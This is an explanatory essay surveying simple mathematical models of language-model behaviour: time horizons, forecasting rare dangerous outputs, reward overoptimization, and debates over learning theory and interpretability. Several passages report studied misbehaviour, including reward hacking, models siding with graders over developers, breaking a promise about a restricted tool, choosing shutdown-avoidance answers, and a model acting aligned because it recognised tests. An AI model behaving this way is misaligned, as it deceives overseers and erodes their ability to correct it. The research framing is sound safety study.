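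Ord's assumption implies that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.322 times its 50 percent horizon. The best agent in METR's first paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. Across all the agents, METR found 80 percent horizons about a fifth as long as the 50 percent ones, which is further from Ord's ratio. METR's figures were already public, so Ord did not predict them in advance, but his ratio requires no fitted constant. His assumption also explains why the two horizons had been doubling at the same speed, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

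People did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4 percent on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixed people of different abilities.

### The two thresholds move apart

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. His essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter:

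P(success) = exp(−(λt)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's original model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every language model, typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The 80 percent horizon is 0.322^(1/k) times the 50 percent one. METR's curve, with the average slope of 0.6 reported in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), gives a similar ratio.

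| Curve or measurement | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 | 0.15 |
| METR's curve with its average slope | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.07 |

A falling failure rate need not mean that agents recover from mistakes. METR records whether an agent finished a task, not when it went wrong, so the curves compare different tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the combined curve will flatten even when every task has a constant failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's data on GPT-5 support it. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally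 runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on fewer than 2 percent of tasks. The half-life therefore describes an average over METR's tasks and is of little use for predicting how an agent will do on any one of them.

LeCun and Ord used the same mathematics for different purposes. LeCun assumed that errors were permanent and wrongly concluded that no amount of training could fix the design. Ord estimated the failure rate from data, expected it to keep falling, and limited his claim to one set of tasks. He had written that a systematic departure from exponential decay would be informative, and he accepted it when Hamilton found one. His formula was still useful because it came fairly close to the measured ratio and gave Hamilton a baseline to test.

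The last row of the table is harder to interpret. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80 percent horizon at 63 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80 percent horizon at more than four and a half hours. After METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50 percent horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value were 5.3 hours and the 80 percent horizon were still about an hour, the ratio would be back at 0.2. METR (2026) also explains that both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so better results on the longest tasks can lower the estimate for 80 percent success. Ord was puzzled by a similar gap for the earlier Opus 4.5 and thought it might be noise. The gap between the two horizons may really have grown, but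 this evidence is too weak to show whether it has.

Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for any model in which each extra minute adds the same risk.

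The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates for high reliability are the least certain. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and that the data cannot show which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring the 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

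### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published figures from its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours.

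Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam extrapolated METR's horizons using the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the results with internal data from OpenAI and Google at 80 percent success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI, so that estimate was about 12 minutes.

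Under the half-life model's constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours should have an 80 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. A horizon of 12 minutes suggests that OpenAI's tasks vary widely in difficulty even when they take people equally long. Udinmwen's figures also suggest this, since agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

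Some of the gap may come from how the figures are compared. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from a different index. Naam also lists the objection that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks. If 15 percent of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon. This objection is weaker at 50 percent success, where OpenAI's figure still implies a horizon of under three hours.

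The kind of task probably explains more. METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most real work requires knowledge of a particular project. Developers can also use automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get more practice at them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and criticizes METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

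METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

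Short internal horizons do not show that AI contributes little to research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its systems could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail half of all three-hour tasks, as GPT-5's results on METR's suite illustrate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Another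 objection on Naam's list is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other laboratories, and outsiders do not have the data to check.

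## Forecasting rare failures and the effects of reward training

A success rate of 99 percent is already hard to measure, and some safety questions concern failures much rarer than 1 in 100. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would give no dangerous answers in about 5 percent of such tests. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a billion prompts would produce about 3 million dangerous answers.

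### The worst prompt in a hundred thousand

A prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a dangerous answer one time in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A researcher can compute it for a particular answer by multiplying the network's probabilities for each token, without waiting for the answer to appear. The researcher therefore learns much more from a thousand such probabilities than from a thousand refusals.

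To extrapolate from them, Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so any extrapolated score converts back into a probability below 1. According to the theory, the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the highest scores obey

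log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the strongest of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. In terms of probabilities, the result is a power law,

−log p = C / n^k

where C and k follow from a and b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the strongest prompt reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4 as n grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Under the power law, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in n.

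| Rank of prompt | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.01 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | forecast |

No prompt in the test worked more than once in 10,000 tries, but the strongest of 100,000 prompts should work about one time in ten. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the strongest prompt in the test had worked only once in 100,000 tries, the forecast in the last row would be about 1 percent instead of 10.

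Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors, which they measured in powers of ten, into factors.

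| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The average error of 50-fold is less serious than it sounds, because the probabilities are often tiny and a few bad misses dominate the average. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. In the tests of the highest probability, the extreme-value method was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

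The last row of the table covers a danger that looking for the single worst prompt would miss. The chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…

If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent.

The researchers also used 100,000 system prompts that set Claude up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made that choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the errors were 14 points, compared with 18 for the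 bell curve.

These are out-of-sample forecasts with only two fitted constants. However, the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so a forecast can be wrong even if the line stays straight.

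### How optimizing a score can make answers worse

Extreme-value forecasts apply to a model that has already been trained. Another simple mathematical model describes how far developers can take training before it does harm. Developers who train on human preferences often build a second network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, at some point the language model's scores improve but its answers don't. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

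Asking people to judge enough answers to measure the effect would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized language models against these smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. They call the large model's score the gold score and the smaller model's score the proxy score.

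They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the original, which is the average amount by which the optimized model's log-probability for its own answers exceeds the original's. They defined the distance d as the square root of this divergence.

The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n sampling. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed different formulas:

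best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the original model, and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

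With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best of 60,000 answers, according to the proxy, is worse than the best of 10.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results accurately, and they call this a true advance prediction. The extrapolation was smaller than the increase in n suggests, because d grew by only 30 percent. They found both formulas by trial and error rather than by derivation, and the formula for reinforcement learning must fail near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

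Both of the law's constants for best-of-n changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and for reinforcement learning only β had to change. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak score for reward models of different sizes. They found no equally clean pattern when they varied the amount of preference data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance.

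The same distance can reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is little guide to a safe distance for the other. Adding a penalty on distance to reinforcement learning did not help, since it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

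Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score cannot explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy score were true quality plus such noise, and quality and noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of quality on average, so more optimization would never lower expected quality. The reward models must therefore have made some other kind of error, such as giving high scores to strange answers unlike those in their training data.

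Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and the best-of-n formula has that form. So these results support the general rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

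There is less evidence about the effect of the language model's size. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. This was surprising because one might expect a stronger model to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Many current models are far larger, and results from two sizes are weak evidence about them.

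### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

A gold score can fall without revealing which behaviors have changed. Biologists face a similar problem when they ask which traits will spread in a population, and several groups have borrowed their mathematics. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average reward more probable, so any trait that is more common in those answers also spreads. In its simplest form, the Price equation from population genetics gives

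change in trait per step = η × covariance of trait and reward

where η is the size of the step. If a share p of answers has the trait and those answers earn Δ more reward on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers cite a source, and that they earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. With the trait in only 0.1 percent of answers it would be 0.0003, about 90 times smaller, and with no such answers it would be zero.

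*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes tests of this equation on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the trait was only correlated with that measure. The equation tracked the trait's rise closely, and a trait that was absent at the start never appeared. But the full Price equation holds exactly when its terms are measured throughout training, so a good match confirms the calculation without showing that the equation can forecast the trait's rise.

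The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to one. Its starting point is the model after fine-tuning on examples but before reinforcement learning. The report combines how common a behavior is at that stage with how much the reward favors it. For the reward R itself, it uses

rate of change of R = κη × σ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards for several answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If every answer earns the same reward, training has no better answers to favor. With rewards of 0 or 1, σ_R is 0.5 when half the answers succeed and about 0.1 when 99 percent do, so progress slows as the success rate nears 100 percent.

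The Beam researchers fitted one constant, κη, on a single run and then predicted the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. This left little room to tune the result. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they accounted for about 62 percent of the variance. They also did better than a baseline that used only the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts. The researchers also warn that the starting model alone is not enough to make predictions, because reinforcement learning can greatly change how common a behavior is.

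### Why variety might favor seeking reward

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

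One such pressure may be the variety of training environments. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to reason about when training selects for reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes it more likely. Training on more kinds of environment should favor strategies that work in all of them, such as working out what earns reward and doing it. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. Each environment has its own local trick, which starts with a weight of 0.1 and works only there. A general strategy starts at 0.0001 and works everywhere. Training lasts 1,000 steps, divided equally among the environments.

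| Environments | Steps in each | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,096 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

With one environment, the trick stays a thousand times as strong as the general strategy. With ten, the general strategy ends up about eight times as strong as the trick, even though it started out much rarer. This calculation leaves out a lot, including the way training slows once a strategy succeeds. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if there is enough extra variety. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

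The argument depends on which general strategies a model already has. Arithmetic and careful reading also help in many environments, and developers want those to spread. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward seeking is one of a family of undesirable motives that training would favor equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Selection on behavior cannot distinguish between motives that lead to the same behavior in training. A good test of the hypothesis would vary only the number of environments, keeping the compute and starting model the same, then measure how strongly each trained model pursues reward.

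### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because the answers a grader would reward are usually the same ones that would help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they differed. A version of a model from late in its training was asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

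Models may distrust such hints in a prompt, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward a certain coding style, such as list comprehensions in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the developer likes them

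If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 25 percent, the gap is 45 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that merely used whichever style it had read about more would have a gap near zero. The researchers set the grader and the developer against each other so that the gap would distinguish these cases.

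They applied the method to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

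The measure also worked on models whose motives the researchers had some control over. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its reward, the model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap alone is not a sign of extreme reward-seeking.

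The o3 results fit the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking. They do not test the hypothesis about variety, because the researchers compared stages of a single run and did not change its mix of environments. The effect may also depend on the training recipe. In a small course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

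### Whether training can remove a behavior entirely

In the selection model, each training step multiplies the odds of a behavior by some factor, so training can make the behavior extremely rare, but no finite number of steps brings its probability to zero. In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved a related theorem using a framework they called behavior expectation bounds. Roughly, under the theorem's assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behavior that still has a probability above zero after training, and longer prompts can make the behavior more likely.

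The argument treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. Suppose the bad part has a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as probable under the bad part as under the good one. After six such sentences, the two parts are about equally likely to be producing the text, and after eight, the bad part has a probability of 99 percent.

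The main objection is that the theorem gives little information about how often a model misbehaves. It applies equally to a model that misbehaves on one ordinary prompt in 100 and to one that does so on one in a trillion, a difference that matters a great deal to developers. It also does not give the length of the necessary prompt for a real network, because nobody knows how to divide such a network into good and bad parts. Jones and colleagues' forecasts estimate rates, but only for prompts like those in the test. An attacker who can search freely for a prompt is closer to the situation in the theorem.

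## How alignment researchers argue about the use of simple models

Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but Wolf and colleagues' theorem could not. Alignment researchers disagree about how often simple models will be useful, and so about how many people should work on them.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

The most ambitious defense of simple models is an April 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging and call it learning mechanics. They cite solvable settings, limiting cases, empirical laws, similarities between networks trained in different ways, and progress on hyperparameters, which developers choose before training. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small network is usually too high for a large one.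 Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the learning rate and the starting weights. With their method, called μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

Another example is gradient descent near a minimum, where the loss is roughly sx²/2, with x the distance from the minimum and s the curvature. Each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so training approaches the minimum only if s is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, every step overshoots the minimum and ends 1.5 times as far away on the other side. In experiments on image classifiers, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there, whatever the learning rate. The formula has no fitted constants, but experimenters found this pattern before theorists explained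 why the curvature stays near the limit and training doesn't diverge. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of the initial rise in realistic networks.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known. The reviewer accepts hyperparameter scaling as an exception, but notes that a toy model of linear layers gives much the same rules. The reviewer also thinks the toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses methods derived from them. These objections apply to elaborate theory and, if anything, support the use of simple models.

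Simon and colleagues want a theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it fails. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was predictive and useful but not fundamental, since it came from a fitted curve. The toy model of superposition was intuitive, but its predictions about large models were imprecise. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably calculate scaling exponents in advance, and that most measurable statistics of a network don't seem to follow any simple law.

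Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of mechanisms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. In their view, theorists would work out how mechanisms form during training and when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that concepts are directions. Interpretability researchers would find things for theorists to explain. For example, they found the months arranged in a circle inside language models, and Karkada and colleagues then derived the circle from word statistics. But the reviewer points out that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithms in any particular network. An auditor therefore could not use it to find out whether a given model has a hidden goal.

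Some skeptics say that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues answer that human experts will probably stay involved in any breakthrough, and that people will need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI. The first answer looks weaker now that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI have each produced a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Lance Fortnow discussed on the blog Computational Complexity in 2026. The second still holds, but it is as much a reason for people to learn a theory that AI has developed as to invent one themselves.

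Golowich and colleagues ask more narrowly for abstractions realistic enough to make testable predictions about deployed models and simple enough to prove theorems about. They think most earlier abstractions covered only certain architectures or tasks, and often could not make precise predictions about modern models. Their own proposal, low logit rank, shows how hard it is to meet both requirements. It led to a new way of selecting training data, but their learning theorem requires a far smaller approximation error than they measured in a real network.

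### Singular learning theory

Some alignment researchers, including those at the organization Timaeus, use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes Bayesian learning, which considers every possible setting of the weights and favors those that fit the data. After n examples, the settings that remain plausible are mostly those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of this region shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), and the theory's main formula follows:

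free energy ≈ n × lowest loss + λ log n

The free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole family of networks gives to the data. A small λ means that many parameter settings are almost as good as the best one. At an ordinary minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2, but at a singular minimum it is smaller. If a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b⁴, λ is 3/4 instead of 1, so a hundred times as much data shrinks the plausible region about 32-fold instead of 100-fold.

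*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the mathematics of singular learning theory (SLT) is correct but often does not apply to realistic networks. One reason is that a tiny change to the loss can remove a singularity. For example, adding 0.001b² to the loss a² + b⁴ makes the minimum ordinary, with a learning coefficient λ of 1, but the singular formula still works well until there are about a million examples. A singular description can therefore be useful over a limited range if large and small effects are clearly separated.

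The critic's main example, a simplified network that learns to write a weight matrix as the product of two smaller ones, has no such separation. The theory requires some of the matrix's singular values to be zero and the rest well above zero. In real weight matrices, the i-th singular value falls roughly as i to a power between −0.3 and −0.5. With a power of −0.4, the values at ranks 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 0.40, 0.16 and 0.06, so there is no clear gap between small and large values. According to the critic, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

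The other example is a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Experiments confirm the predictions of a different theory, which treats neurons as random draws from one distribution. In that theory, the main part of the free energy does not come from any singularity.

The critic leaves out much of the mathematics, and the matrix example is itself a toy model, so these cases don't refute the whole program. The critic also praises the program's measurements. For instance, estimates of λ track the complexity of the algorithms learned by networks that generalize and networks that memorize. Researchers can use such measurements without assuming that singularities explain them.

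### Behavior first

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025), Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer argue that researchers should catalogue what models do before trying to explain why. They imagine a "Newformer" that outperforms every transformer but has no attention heads, is too expensive to retrain, and behaves unlike its smaller versions. Methods for studying attention would be useless on it, just as methods for visualizing the gates in older recurrent networks are useless on transformers. But researchers could still check whether it copies from the prompt or repeats phrases.

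Holtzman and colleagues define a behavior as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. They look for rules that minimize

length of the rule + α × remaining uncertainty about the output

where α is larger when the rule has to cover more outputs. Suppose that half of a model's answers get stuck in a loop, and a rule predicts exactly which ones. The rule saves one bit per answer, so if it takes 500 bits to write down, it pays for itself after 500 answers.

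By this definition, a behavior is a simple model. The disagreement is about whether such models should describe outputs or internal mechanisms. The extended logit matrix describes only outputs, and it gave similar results for transformers and Mamba, which supports Holtzman and colleagues' claim that behavioral descriptions carry over to new architectures. Their thought experiment is less persuasive against extrapolating from small models, because it assumes that small Newformers are a poor guide to the large one, while small models were a very good guide to GPT-4's loss.

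In his 2022 essays *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt argued that larger systems can be qualitatively different from smaller ones, and that researchers should therefore use thought experiments as well as trends. GPT-4's unexpected success on Hindsight Neglect fits his claim about larger systems. His case for thought experiments is harder to assess, because they rarely produce a number that researchers could check by measurement.

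A theory that has passed every test so far can still fail under new conditions. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the example of Newton's formula for kinetic energy, which is accurate to within one part in a billion for a satellite in orbit but gives less than a third of the true value at 90 percent of the speed of light. The essay argues that a theory of AI minds would face its hardest test when an AI first had a real opportunity to seize power, a situation nobody can fully reproduce in a laboratory. This is a strong argument against relying on a simple model in that situation, but a weaker one against using a simple model to forecast a language model's loss, where mistakes usually do less harm.

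The same essay predicts that a better understanding of AI will make it more capable before making it safer. The learning-rate recipe fits this prediction because it makes large models cheaper to develop and has no obvious benefit for alignment.

### The turn to practical tests

Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

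The main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time, but only because it had become much better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This result is evidence against elaborate methods, but it relies on a simple model, because subtracting a direction works only if the linear representation hypothesis is at least roughly true.

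The DeepMind team also regretted how it had judged autoencoders in 2024. It had tracked their reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more from its failed prediction that probes on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data.

### Tractable problems and unreported failures

People on both sides worry that researchers choose problems for the wrong reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that an intellectually satisfying question can take up months without mattering for safety. In the Alignment Forum discussion of that paper, a commenter named Richard objected that focusing on impact within ten years steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered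 that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for following curiosity, because few people remember the curious scientists whose theories led nowhere. But proxy tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching only models that write down their intention to lie.

The evidence about simple models may be biased toward successes, as the examples of Newton and Darwin may be. Suppose 40 groups each test a worthless theory that has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to succeed. On average, two will appear to succeed. If only those two groups publish, readers will see two correct predictions and no failures. Nobody seems to have counted the simple models of language models that researchers have tried and dropped, so the size of this bias is unknown.

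Many failures probably go unreported. A commenter thanked Nanda for explaining the team's change of direction and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to try a few different problems before going deep into one. This advice is sensible for each person, but abandoned projects rarely become papers. Announcing predictions in advance helps only if researchers also publish the ones that fail, as the DeepMind team did with its autoencoder probes.

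### Advice on research taste

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends testing an explanation with a falsifiable prediction, stated in terms that don't depend on the explanation. For example, "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this autoencoder feature seems to represent awareness of being tested", because researchers can check for blackmail without trusting the autoencoder.

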